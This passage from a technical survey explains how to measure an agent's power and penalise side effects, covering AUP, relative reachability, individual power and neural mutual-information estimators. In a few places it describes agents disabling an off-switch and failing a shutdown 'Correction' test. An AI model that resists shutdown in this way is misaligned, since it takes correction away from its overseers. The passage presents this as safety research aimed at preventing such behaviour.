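where R is the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the penalty independent of the units of reward.

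Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 8 if it does nothing. Knocking over a vase leaves the first at 10 and reduces the second to 2. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 18, so at λ = 0.67 the robot loses 0.22 of reward. A four-step detour delays the task reward, which at γ = 0.996 reduces its value by less than 2%, so the robot walks around the vase.

The AUP penalty uses the same goal values as average optimal value, but it counts both gains and losses, so it can be positive even when the average stays the same. For example, suppose an agent leaves a page where it can reach either of two outcomes with certainty for a page with two different ones, and can't go back. POWER is 0.667 on both pages, but the value of an individual goal rises or falls by 0.267 on average.

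The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would permit this.

The researchers tested AUP on five small gridworlds. In each trial, they drew 30 auxiliary reward functions that gave every state a uniform random number, and a Q-learner spent 6,000 episodes learning their Q-values, the first 4,000 of them exploring at random. The main AUP agent also had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead. The agent had to do the following:

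- *Options*: reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner
- *Damage*: reach a goal without bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- *Correction*: let itself be switched off, even though this prevents it from reaching its goal
- *Offset*: rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards
- *Interference*: reach a goal without stopping a pallet on its way to a person

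| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
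| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures show why the choice of baseline matters. An agent that compares the world with its starting state treats the pallet's movement as damage and stops it. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted puts the rescued vase back, because the vase would have broken in that world. At each step, AUP with planning instead compares acting with doing nothing.

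The model-free version fails *Correction* because it compares acting with doing nothing over only one step. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now seems to change little. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on and γ is 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, though shutdown would change that goal's value by 250. The planning version avoids this mistake by following each action with inaction up to the ninth step.

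Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises losing access to states, would pass all five tests if it used the same comparisons. The table is therefore better evidence that those comparisons help than that random reward functions do.

In the crate test, five auxiliary reward functions were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that optimal values for different reward functions are correlated. The small number is also less surprising when the loss of options is large. If an irreversible push cuts off half of the possible outcomes, a random reward function's highest-reward outcome is among those lost with probability 1/2, so the probability that all five keep theirs is 1/32. Detecting a loss this large takes far fewer reward functions than the 1,700 needed to rank A and C.

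The results also show a direct sign of solver error. Performance in the crate test was best at a γ of about 0.996 and declined as γ approached 1, because the Q-learner needed more experience to learn accurate auxiliary values. A low γ made the agent reluctant even to move, because the auxiliary values then depended on its immediate surroundings.

### From random rewards to one learned reward

SafeLife is a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves about the grid and can create or destroy cells. It must either build grey cells in marked places (the "append" tasks) or remove red ones (the "prune" tasks). Most levels also contain fragile green patterns that don't affect the task reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from the arrangement they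 would have reached without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to this score.

SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. If every observation gets its own random reward, experience of one observation doesn't help predict the reward of another, and learning the Q-values would take far too many samples. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) therefore used a single reward function with more structure. The agent first explores at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, learns to reduce each observation to one number, which becomes the auxiliary reward. A second network learns the Q-values for this reward over a million steps. The agent then trains on the task for 3.9 million steps while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

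The main baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. AUP used PPO with the penalty added. The results were averaged over several sets of randomly generated levels, and the agents were evaluated on their training levels.

 

| Task | AUP's side effects compared with PPO | AUP's reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | higher |
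| prune-still-easy | about 75% | similar |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn (new cells keep appearing at random) | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level, caused fewer side effects than AUP in prune-still-easy and append-still but earned less reward. In append-spawn, where the level changes by itself, that agent wandered and usually earned nothing. A version of AUP that replaced the autoencoder with a random weighting of the pixels in a shrunken image caused half as many side effects as PPO in append-spawn but did little to reduce them in two of the other tasks.

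The size of AUP's benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on append-still-easy, AUP with the same default settings caused just over half the side effects that PPO did, compared with 28% in the main experiment. Turner and colleagues note that performance seems sensitive to which levels the generator produces.

They also varied the number of auxiliary reward functions between 1, 2, 4 and 8. To their surprise, four and eight did worse than one, whereas in the gridworlds a larger number had reduced side effects. But this comparison provides little evidence about the value of averaging over more goals, because the default autoencoder has only one output, so by the paper's description any further reward functions are copies or rescalings of the first. Adding them only increases the number of separately trained Q-networks, each with its own errors. Autoencoders with more outputs allow different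 goals, but they also mostly led to more side effects, and the researchers found their rewards harder to learn.

Optimal value under one learned reward is a poor estimate of average optimal value. The reward isn't a fair draw from the intended distribution, because the autoencoder learns whatever features help it reconstruct the scenes a randomly moving agent sees. Even a fair draw would give a standard error of σ, which is 0.236 in state A, and a single draw gives no way to estimate σ. Option value is always zero for a single goal, so the method can't distinguish a state that offers many choices from one that happens to score well on that goal.

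AUP can still reduce side effects as long as the auxiliary value changes when the agent does something destructive. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the optimal value of many reward functions at once, so almost any one of them would be enough to detect the damage. The experiments fit this explanation but don't measure whether these values fall together. The researchers also suggest that the penalty may help training, since the AUP agent learned some tasks faster than PPO did. Fewer disturbed green cells are therefore good evidence that the penalty is useful, but weak evidence that the agent has preserved its power in general.

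### Choosing the distribution of goals

The estimate depends on which goals one averages over, even with unlimited draws and a perfect solver. For example, suppose one page links to nine versions of an article that differ only in layout, and another links to two unrelated services. If every outcome has an independent uniform reward, POWER is 0.9 on the first page and 0.667 on the second. If all nine versions always have the same reward, POWER on the first page is only 0.5. If a fraction q of goals assign the same reward to all nine versions and the rest assign independent rewards, POWER on the first page is 0.9 − 0.4q, which is higher than on the second page when q is below about 0.58.

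Independent rewards are easy to draw and require no judgment about which goals are sensible, but they make POWER depend on how finely the model divides the world into states. If an agent writes text and rewards are drawn independently over whole histories, two histories that differ only by a comma would count as separate outcomes. This is a state abstraction problem.

The alternative is to average over goals that someone might have. Turner and colleagues suggest training a robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using the Q-values from those tasks as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious job. Turner's game, in which a human announces the objective late, also supports this approach, since the relevant goals are the ones the human might plausibly announce. Averaging over such goals ignores differences that nobody cares about, but it also leaves out any goal that the designers failed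 to imagine. Computing POWER under several distributions would at least show whether a ranking depends on the choice of distribution.

For language model agents, written tasks can replace reward functions. An agent's average score on a list of tasks, all attempted from a given starting state, is a version of the sampled-reward estimate. The task writers supply the distribution, and the agent serves as the solver. At a success rate of 60%, a random sample of 200 tasks gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Running the same list from a logged-out browser and then a logged-in one would estimate how much power the login adds. But if the writers had chosen only tasks that involve reading public pages, the login would appear to add nothing.

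## Counting reachable states and attainable goals

One way to avoid depending on task writers is to treat reaching each state as a separate task. The score is then a version of the reachable-state count. Each state should be weighted by how quickly and reliably the agent can reach it, so that a page fifty clicks away, or one that appears only by luck, counts less than a page behind a working link.

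### Discounted and relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Avoiding Side Effects Using Relative Reachability*, grade reachability by distance and by chance. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to reach y. If the agent never gets there, γ^N is zero. At γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can certainly reach in three steps has a reachability of 0.73. A state that it reaches in one step half the time, and otherwise never, has 0.45. Adding up R(x; y) over all y gives a graded count.

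Like AUP, this work aimed to penalize side effects. The obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where R(s; s′) measures how reachable the baseline state s′ is from the agent's current state s. The baseline is the state things would be in if the agent had done nothing. This penalty can fail to distinguish reversible side effects from irreversible ones, as a crate test like the one for AUP shows. The agent can push the crate into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. On the longer route, the agent can later push the crate back, but it then stands on the other side of the crate, so it can't return to the exact baseline state on either route. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter one.

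Relative reachability compares what the agent can reach from the two states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. A crate in the corner rules out every state in which the crate is somewhere else, while a crate pushed sideways rules out far fewer, so the agent now takes the longer route. Only losses enter the sum, so exchanging old options for equally many new ones incurs a penalty, as it does under AUP.

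### Tasks the agent might get later

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks*, reach almost the same formula from a different starting point. They suppose that the current task may end at any step, and that the agent then receives a new one, which is to reach goal state i, with probability F(i). The agent earns a bonus for being in a good position when this happens:

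bonus(s) = β Σ_i F(i) V*_i(s)

Here β sets the size of the bonus, and V*_i(s), the optimal value of the new task, equals R(s; i). If every state is equally likely to be the goal, the bonus is proportional to the graded count.

An agent with this bonus has an incentive to interfere with people. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person about to eat it. Some possible future tasks need the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt. To remove this incentive, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that does nothing during the current task, and rewards the agent for a future task only if the reference agent could complete it too. In a deterministic environment, V*_i(s) then becomes the smaller of R(s; i) and R(s′; i), where s′ is the reference agent's state. Since min(a, b) = b − max(b − a, 0), the new bonus equals a term that the agent can't influence minus β times the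 relative reachability penalty.

In the gridworld tests, an agent using this version left the sushi alone and avoided side effects more effectively than one penalized for irreversible actions. The proof that this version gives the agent no reason to interfere covers only deterministic environments.

### Why luck raises the count

In state B of the running example, the agent lands in one of four outcomes at random, so the raw count is 4. Grading helps because it gives each outcome a reachability of 0.25γ, for a total of γ, the same as for a page with a single working link. The total would still be γ if B had four thousand outcomes, because their probabilities add up to 1.

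But grading doesn't fully separate luck from control. Suppose an agent can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. It can reach any of the four outcomes with probability 0.5, so its total is 2γ. State A, with two certain outcomes, has the same total. Empowerment is also the same in both cases, at 1 bit, because the outcome always reveals the agent's choice.

### Individual power

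Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that does separate them. They want an AI system, which they call the robot, to preserve the power of the people around it, so the measure describes a person's power as the robot estimates it. A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The capability C_g(s) is 1 if s belongs to g, and 0 if everything has ended without reaching g. Otherwise

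C_g(s) = γ · E[C_g(s′)]

where E averages over the next state s′ if the person acts as someone with goal g would. Worked backwards from the end, this gives the discounted probability that the person attains g if they try. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals in a set:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

If the person always acts optimally and each goal is a single state, C_g(s) is the reachability of that state. If ζ = 1 as well, individual power is the logarithm of the graded count.

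Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. Adding an unreachable goal must change nothing, and delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations gives more power. Together with some technical conditions, these requirements mean that each term in the sum must be C_g raised to some exponent. The logarithm comes from requiring that power over two independent situations equal the sum of the power over each. Someone who can reach any one of two goals with certainty in one situation, and any one of three in another, has six combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 2 + log₂ 3.

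Another axiom requires power to increase when some probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ must be greater than 1. With ζ = 1, such a move has no effect. With ζ = 2, changing the capabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2 raises their contribution from 0.52 to 0.68.

The table gives the results for a fully rational person, with one goal per outcome and γ = 1.

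| State | Graded count | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two certain outcomes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: four outcomes at random | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| C: four outcomes, 70% reliable | 2.8 | 1.49 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Choice of two coin tosses | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With ζ = 2, the coin tosses score one bit lower than A. State C's sum is 1.96, slightly below A's 2, and would exceed A's if C's actions were 71% reliable.

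Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 partly because of state B. Four outcomes that can each be reached with certainty would give 2 bits, and they find it natural that four outcomes entirely up to chance should give −2. However, their framework normally requires the goals to cover every state, so the current state always counts as one goal already attained. This adds 1 to each sum, which gives 1.58 bits for A, 1.57 for C and 0.32 for B. The ranking stays the same, but the values for four certain outcomes and four chance outcomes are no longer opposites.

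A measure that favors reliability can also favor making the decision for the person. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe a robot that can do task A or task B but doesn't know which one the person wants. If the robot offers two labelled buttons and the person never errs, the person has 1 bit of power. If the buttons are unlabelled, the person has to guess, so each goal has probability 0.5 and the person has −1 bit. If the robot simply does A, one goal is certain and the other impossible, which gives 0 bits. The measure therefore ranks simply doing A above letting the person guess. Even labelled buttons score higher than doing A only if the person presses the right one more than 71% of the time.

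### The model of the person

Before the robot can compute any capability, it needs a model of how the person behaves, which includes their error rates. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With ζ = 2, their power is 0.72 bits for two options and peaks at 1.47 bits for nine. With a hundred options, they pick the right one only 9% of the time, and their power is −0.25 bits. Empowerment, which ignores such errors, is 6.64 bits for the same hundred options.

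Under the same model, a robot has reason to ask for confirmation. In one of the 2026 paper's examples, a person choosing between two commands errs 10% of the time at each step, and γ is 0.99. Obeying immediately gives each goal a capability of 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay.

These results depend on the accuracy of the behaviour model. A robot that overestimates how well people handle long menus will offer menus that are too long and wrongly calculate that it has empowered them.

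### How individual power relates to channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment when a fully rational person makes a single choice, each outcome is one goal and ζ is 1. The table agrees, with equality everywhere except in state C. For larger ζ, the bound applies to a different quantity:

I(s) ≥ max over p(a) of [I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A)]

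The right-hand side is the mutual information minus a penalty for the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. With ζ = 2, it equals the individual power in state B, at −2 bits, but in state C it is −0.71 bits, well below the individual power there. Individual power may then be smaller than ordinary empowerment, as it is for the coin tosses.

The bound fails when people make mistakes. On the hundred-option menu, individual power with ζ = 1 is 3.20 bits, less than half of the empowerment. The bound can also fail when the goals aren't the individual outcomes. In the example with seven switches, a person has 9 bits of empowerment but can't attain any goal. For choices over several steps, Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that similar inequalities hold.

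Ruiz-Serra and colleagues bound empowerment from the other side, and their result allows for human error and several steps. They imagine an observer who sees what happened and guesses which of N equally likely goals the person was pursuing. If people usually attain their goals, and no course of events satisfies two goals at once, the observer usually guesses right. Events must then carry information about the goal, and this information has to pass through the person's actions. The resulting lower bound on empowerment is

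log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − (1/N) Σ_g C_g^ζ

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. (If e exceeds (N − 1)/N, the bound is zero.) With ζ = 1, e is 0.3 in state C and the bound is 0.64 bits, which is exactly the empowerment. Small checks like this are worth making because, by the paper's own statement, the language model Claude carried out the derivations.

The bounds are usually looser. In the 1,000 random environments described earlier, which meet all of Heitzig and Potham's conditions, empowerment averaged 0.59 bits. The lower bound averaged 0.27 bits and individual power averaged 1.23 bits, both different from average empowerment by a factor of about two.

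Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound that an evaluator could compute from usage logs. It needs the share P of sessions in which users attained the goal they were pursuing, and the average number K of listed goals that a session satisfied, intended or not. K/N is the success rate one would expect by chance. The users' empowerment is then at least

P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

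If users attain their goal in 80% of sessions, and the average session satisfies 2 of 20 listed goals, the bound is 1.97 bits. Someone must label each session with the user's goal, which may be the hard part. The evaluator must also check that P is above K/N, because the formula also gives a positive number when users succeed less often than chance. Without this check, an interface in which every button does something other than its label could score well.

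### Learning individual power in a gridworld

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested whether a robot could learn to increase a person's power without knowing what the person wanted. A locked door separated a simulated person from the cell they were trying to reach, and only the robot could fetch the key. The set of possible goals had one for every open cell.

The program first learned how the person would pursue each goal, assuming that the robot might take the least helpful action available. It then froze this behaviour and trained the robot with a reward that rose with the person's individual power, using ζ = 2 and γ = 0.99. Both learners were tabular, storing a separate value for each state and action, and used decaying exploration bonuses. In all five training runs, the robot picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

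This shows that the measure can guide learning in a small world. The experiment gives little evidence about whether individual power is better than the alternatives, because opening the door also raises the reachable-state count and empowerment, and there was no comparison robot that maximised either.

In larger environments, a program could estimate the sum in the formula from a sample of goals instead of going through them all, because the sum is the number of goals times the average of C_g^ζ. The 2025 paper sketches neural networks that take the goal as an input. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on scalable estimation and empirical tests, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

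Estimating capabilities from trial runs can easily give a result for ζ = 1 when ζ = 2 is intended. If the program tries each goal once and records 1 for success and 0 for failure, squaring these values doesn't change them. State C then gets an average sum of 2.8 instead of 1.96 and ranks above A. To estimate the sum for ζ = 2, the program can try each goal twice and count it only if both attempts succeed, which happens with probability C_g².

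### Which goals to include

Individual power, like POWER, depends on which goals one includes. The page with nine layouts of one article scores 3.17 bits if each layout is a separate goal and 0 if all nine are one goal. The page with two unrelated services scores 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham identify this dependence as a source of distortion, because people can divide some goals into many more variants than others. They also warn that whoever specifies the goals may choose a convenient set, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot rewarded for individual power could do the same.

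One remedy is to make every state a goal, so that no one has to choose which goals to count. The 2026 paper offers this as an alternative that also simplifies the calculation. The 2025 paper had rejected a similar idea, using single end states as goals, because describing the world in more detail changes the results. For example, suppose one of A's two links leads to a page that shows one of two advertisements at random. If the advertisements are treated as two separate goals, each has a capability of 0.5. With ζ = 2, the sum falls from 2 to 1.5 and A's power from 1 bit to 0.58, although the person has lost nothing they care about. With ζ = 1, the sum would stay at 2, so this sensitivity to detail comes from preferring reliability.

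In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) equate empowerment with the number of skills an agent can execute from a state, so the method used to learn the skills determines what gets counted.

Heitzig and Potham would rather take the goals from a language model, which contains a lot of information about what people generally want. This would require no data about any particular person, but they don't try it in either paper. A model asked to list what someone might want from a web page could return the same wish in several wordings, so duplicates would need to be merged or given smaller weights. The formula allows weights, and in the 2026 paper they suggest updating them as the robot learns what the person wants. The robot would then gradually shift from keeping options open to pursuing the person's likely goals.

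## Estimating empowerment with learned lower bounds

Empowerment needs no list of goals, but most of the methods described so far for computing it require either transition probabilities or the assumption that actions have roughly linear effects. Researchers can avoid both requirements by training a neural network to predict which action led to a given outcome. If the network predicts well on cases it wasn't trained on, the actions must have affected the outcomes, and the quality of its predictions gives a lower bound on the mutual information between actions and outcomes.

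### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mutual information is symmetric, so its formula also holds with the action and the outcome exchanged:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

An experimenter who draws the actions at random knows H(A | s) exactly. The remaining uncertainty, H(A | S′, s), depends on the true posterior p(a | s′, s), the probability of each action given the outcome, which nobody knows in a large environment. Barber and Agakov's solution was to replace the posterior with a learned decoder q(a | s′, s). The average of −log₂ q, called the log loss, is smallest when q equals the true posterior, so a wrong decoder can only overstate the remaining uncertainty. This gives a variational bound:

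I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | S′, s)]

The right-hand side is smaller than the left by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true posterior and the decoder. KL divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

In state A of the running example, two equally likely actions have two distinct outcomes, so H(A | s) is 1 bit and a perfect decoder gives the full 1 bit. Suppose instead that the decoder always puts a probability of 0.9 on one of the actions and is right 90% of the time. The bound is then

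1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits

The estimate leaves out nearly half of the agent's control, although the decoder errs only one time in ten. This decoder is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. If it were equally accurate but assigned probability 0.999 to each guess, the bound would fall to 0.002 bits, and at 0.9999 it would fall to −0.33 bits.

The inequality only holds on data that the decoder wasn't fitted to. Suppose a page has two buttons that both open a random article from a large encyclopedia. A decoder that memorised which button preceded which article would score 1 bit on its training data, though the agent has no control over which article opens.

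Even a perfect decoder gives only the mutual information for the action probabilities in use, so estimating empowerment also requires learning the action probabilities that maximize this information.

### Learning which action sequences to try

Mohamed and Rezende learn both parts from images. A convolutional network compresses the starting and final images. The decoder then predicts the actions between them one at a time, so its size depends on the number of steps, not the number of possible sequences. They train the decoder with ordinary supervised learning on the agent's past experience.

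For a fixed decoder, the best distribution over action sequences is

ω(a | s) = exp(β E[ln q(a | S′, s)]) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all sequences. If β is 1 and the decoder is the exact posterior for the current distribution, this is the Blahut–Arimoto update. The method alternates between improving the decoder and improving the distribution.

The matching estimate of empowerment is ln Z(s)/β, but computing Z(s) exactly requires a sum over every action sequence. Mohamed and Rezende therefore train two more networks, one that outputs a distribution h(a | s) and one that outputs a single number ψ(s), so that ln h(a | s) + ψ(s) approximates β ln q(a | S′, s). Because the probabilities in h sum to 1, ψ(s) must approximate ln Z(s), so they use ψ(s)/β as the empowerment estimate.

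This last step weakens the guarantee. With discrete actions and β of at least 1, ln Z(s)/β can't exceed the empowerment, but ψ(s)/β comes from a regression, which can err in either direction. β also changes the scale of the estimate. At β = 2, even a perfect decoder would give state A only 0.5 bits. Values above 1 limit the randomness of the actions, which can otherwise grow without limit when actions are continuous.

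The estimates produced sensible behaviour in environments with too many states for exact calculation. With a five-step horizon, empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened. In a maze filling with lava, an agent that always took the action with the highest expected empowerment built a wall and survived. Exact values are available only for smaller static rooms, where Mohamed and Rezende found that the estimates matched them closely.

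*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) later used a one-step version to stop a learned policy from copying demonstrations too narrowly. Its decoder predicts a single action and learns by minimising squared error. Estimating empowerment in bits from this decoder would require assuming how widely the true action scatters around the prediction, and the estimate would depend on that assumption.

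### Skills in place of action sequences

A decoder of action sequences wastes effort on differences that may not matter, such as which of ten routes the agent took to a door. Skill-based methods instead give the policy an additional input z, called a skill, and train it to behave differently for different values of z. The program draws a skill, runs it and trains a decoder to recover z from the result:

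I(Z; S′ | s) ≥ H(Z | s) + E[log₂ q(Z | S′, s)]

The policy can react to events along the way, so this approach suits closed-loop empowerment. "Variational Intrinsic Control", by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, learns the distribution over skills along with the skills. "Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN), by Eysenbach and colleagues, keeps the distribution fixed and uniform, and its decoder predicts the skill from the states visited during the run.

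Even with a good decoder, these estimates lie below the empowerment, because the skills may cover only part of what the agent could do. With fifty skills, the estimate can be at most 5.6 bits. The decoder can also prevent the agent from finding better skills. Suppose two skills both lead to outcome x, where the decoder assigns each a probability of 0.5. A change to the policy then makes the second skill lead to a new outcome y. The decoder has not been trained on y and happens to assign the first skill a probability of 0.9 there. The true information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, but the estimate falls from 0 to −1.16 bits, so the program rejects the change.

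### Predicting the outcome from the action

The same mutual information can be estimated in the forward direction, from how much the action helps to predict the outcome:

I(A; S′ | s) = E[log₂ (p(S′ | A, s) / p(S′ | s))]

Here, the learned model predicts outcomes. If the denominator were known exactly, replacing only the numerator with a learned model would give a lower bound. But an environment that needs a learned numerator usually needs a learned denominator too, and errors in the denominator can raise the estimate. In state B, where four outcomes occur at random, suppose the numerator is correct but the denominator gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The estimate is then 0.07 bits, even though the agent has no control over the outcome.

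If the denominator is the average of the numerator's model over all actions, the estimate is again guaranteed to be a lower bound, because the ratio then defines a decoder. Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS), by Sharma and colleagues, applies the forward form to skills but averages over only a random sample of them. If the sample misses other skills that lead to the same outcome, the denominator is too small and the estimate can be too high. Zhao and colleagues found that DIAYN and DADS both recovered the right pattern of empowerment for a ball in a box but not for a pendulum.

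A forward model of a web page has to predict thousands of characters, most of which don't depend on the agent. Language models make this more feasible than it sounds. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) trained one model to predict a text by itself and another to predict it from a related text. Their difference-of-entropies estimator estimates mutual information as the difference in the models' log losses. It gave 55 bits for English-German translation pairs and 120 bits for related news articles. For shuffled pairs, where the answer should be about zero, it gave −2.6 and −2.4 bits. An error of that size hardly matters next to 120 bits, but it would be serious for an agent choosing one of 50 links, because that choice carries at most 5.6 bits.

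### Scoring pairs of actions and outcomes

A decoder's probabilities must add up to 1 over all actions, which is inconvenient when the possible actions are numerous or unknown. One can instead train a network f(a, s′) to give any number as a score for a pair. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) derives several estimators by writing the decoder as

q(a | s′) = p(a) e^f(a, s′) / Z(s′)

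where Z(s′) is the average of e^f(a, s′) over actions drawn without regard to the outcome. The decoder bound becomes E[f] − E[ln Z(S′)], in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The estimators differ in how they deal with Z.

Mutual Information Neural Estimation, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in *MINE* (2018), uses an inequality by Donsker and Varadhan:

I(A; S′) ≥ E_real[f] − ln E_shuffled[e^f]

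The first average is over actions paired with the outcomes that followed them, and the second is over the same actions and outcomes recombined at random. In state A, scoring real pairs ln 9 and mismatched pairs 0 gives a bound of 0.85 bits, which approaches 1 bit as the gap between the scores grows.

The inequality holds for any scoring function when the averages cover unlimited data, but an estimate from a finite batch can be far too high. For example, if a state has 1,000 actions, each with its own outcome, the true value is 10 bits. Suppose the network scores real pairs at 50 and mismatched pairs at 0. A shuffled pair matches by chance once in 1,000 times, so a batch of 64 shuffled pairs contains no match 94% of the time. The estimate is then 50 nats, or 72 bits. If the batch contains one match, the estimate drops to 6 bits.

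*Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (Kumar, 2018) applied MINE to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with batches of 64. A learned forward model supplied the outcomes that would follow from other actions. Using the estimate as a reward let a standard learner consistently leave the first room, while the same learner scored nothing without it. The game has only 18 actions, so one-step empowerment can't exceed 4.2 bits and unseen matches are less of a problem than above. The estimate was therefore a useful incentive to explore, but Kumar didn't compare it with exact values. The estimate also uses the policy's own actions, which makes it closer to effective empowerment than to the maximum.

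In *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019), Song and Ermon confirm that MINE has high variance on small batches. They reduce the variance by capping e^f in the second term, but the result is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. They propose three consistency tests that don't require knowing the true mutual information. An estimate should be zero for independent quantities, should not rise with further processing of the data, and should double for two independent copies of the data. No estimator they tried passed all three tests. Scoring methods failed the doubling test when the mutual information was large, while methods that model the distributions failed the other two when it was small. Methods that model the distributions could therefore give a positive empowerment estimate for an agent that has no control.

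### Picking the true outcome from a batch

InfoNCE, introduced by van den Oord and colleagues in 2018, gives up large values in exchange for stability. The network sees an action and K candidate outcomes, one of which really followed it, and must pick that one. It gives each candidate a probability proportional to e^f, and the estimate is

log₂ K + E[log₂ (probability given to the true outcome)]

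This has the same form as the decoder bound, with log₂ K as the initial uncertainty. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. Even for a finite batch, its expected value never exceeds the mutual information if the network is evaluated on data it wasn't trained on.

The table shows what a perfect scoring network would return with K = 256 for a state whose outcomes are equally likely and each identify one action.

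| Distinct outcomes | True mutual information (bits) | Expected InfoNCE estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.99 |
| 256 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 8.0 |

The estimate is already low at 256 outcomes because the same outcome sometimes appears more than once among the candidates. Beyond that, it hardly distinguishes a state with a thousand options from one with a million. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) uses InfoNCE in physics, where the limit doesn't matter because the quantities are only a few bits. The limit also doesn't matter for a single click on a page with 50 links, but five such clicks can carry 28.2 bits, which would require a batch of 312 million.

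Poole and colleagues compared the main estimators on Gaussian data with known mutual information in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019). When the batch was small and the true value large, InfoNCE had low variance but a large downward bias. Another estimator, NWJ (named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), had no bias when given the ideal scores but varied greatly between batches. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) notes that NWJ's variance grows exponentially with the true value. Poole and colleagues also constructed mixtures of the two estimators, which can have a smaller total error than either.

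### Removing what the state already predicts

The candidate outcomes in InfoNCE should all come from the same starting state. On a live website an agent may never see the same page twice, so the candidates come from different pages. The network can then often pick the right outcome by recognising the website, without considering the action. The score therefore measures how much information the state and action together give about the future, including information that doesn't depend on the action.

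Myers and colleagues subtract this part in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their aim is a robot that increases a person's effective empowerment without working out what the person wants. InfoNCE trains two scores for a possible future state g:

- one based on the current state and both the robot's and the person's actions, which approaches log p(g | state, both actions) − log p(g) plus a constant
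- one that leaves out the person's action, which approaches log p(g | state, robot's action) − log p(g) plus another constant

The future state lies a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. Each score is the dot product of two learned vectors, one for the present and one for the future. Myers and colleagues call these vectors contrastive successor representations. Subtracting one score from the other cancels log p(g) and leaves the additional information from the person's action, plus an unknown constant.

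The difference can be above or below the true value, because the errors in the two scores don't have to cancel. The constant doesn't matter for training the robot, since adding the same amount everywhere leaves the ranking of its actions unchanged. An evaluator who wants a figure in bits would have to remove it, for example by using the fact that the true ratio p(g | state, both actions)/p(g | state, robot's action) averages 1 over the person's choice of actions.

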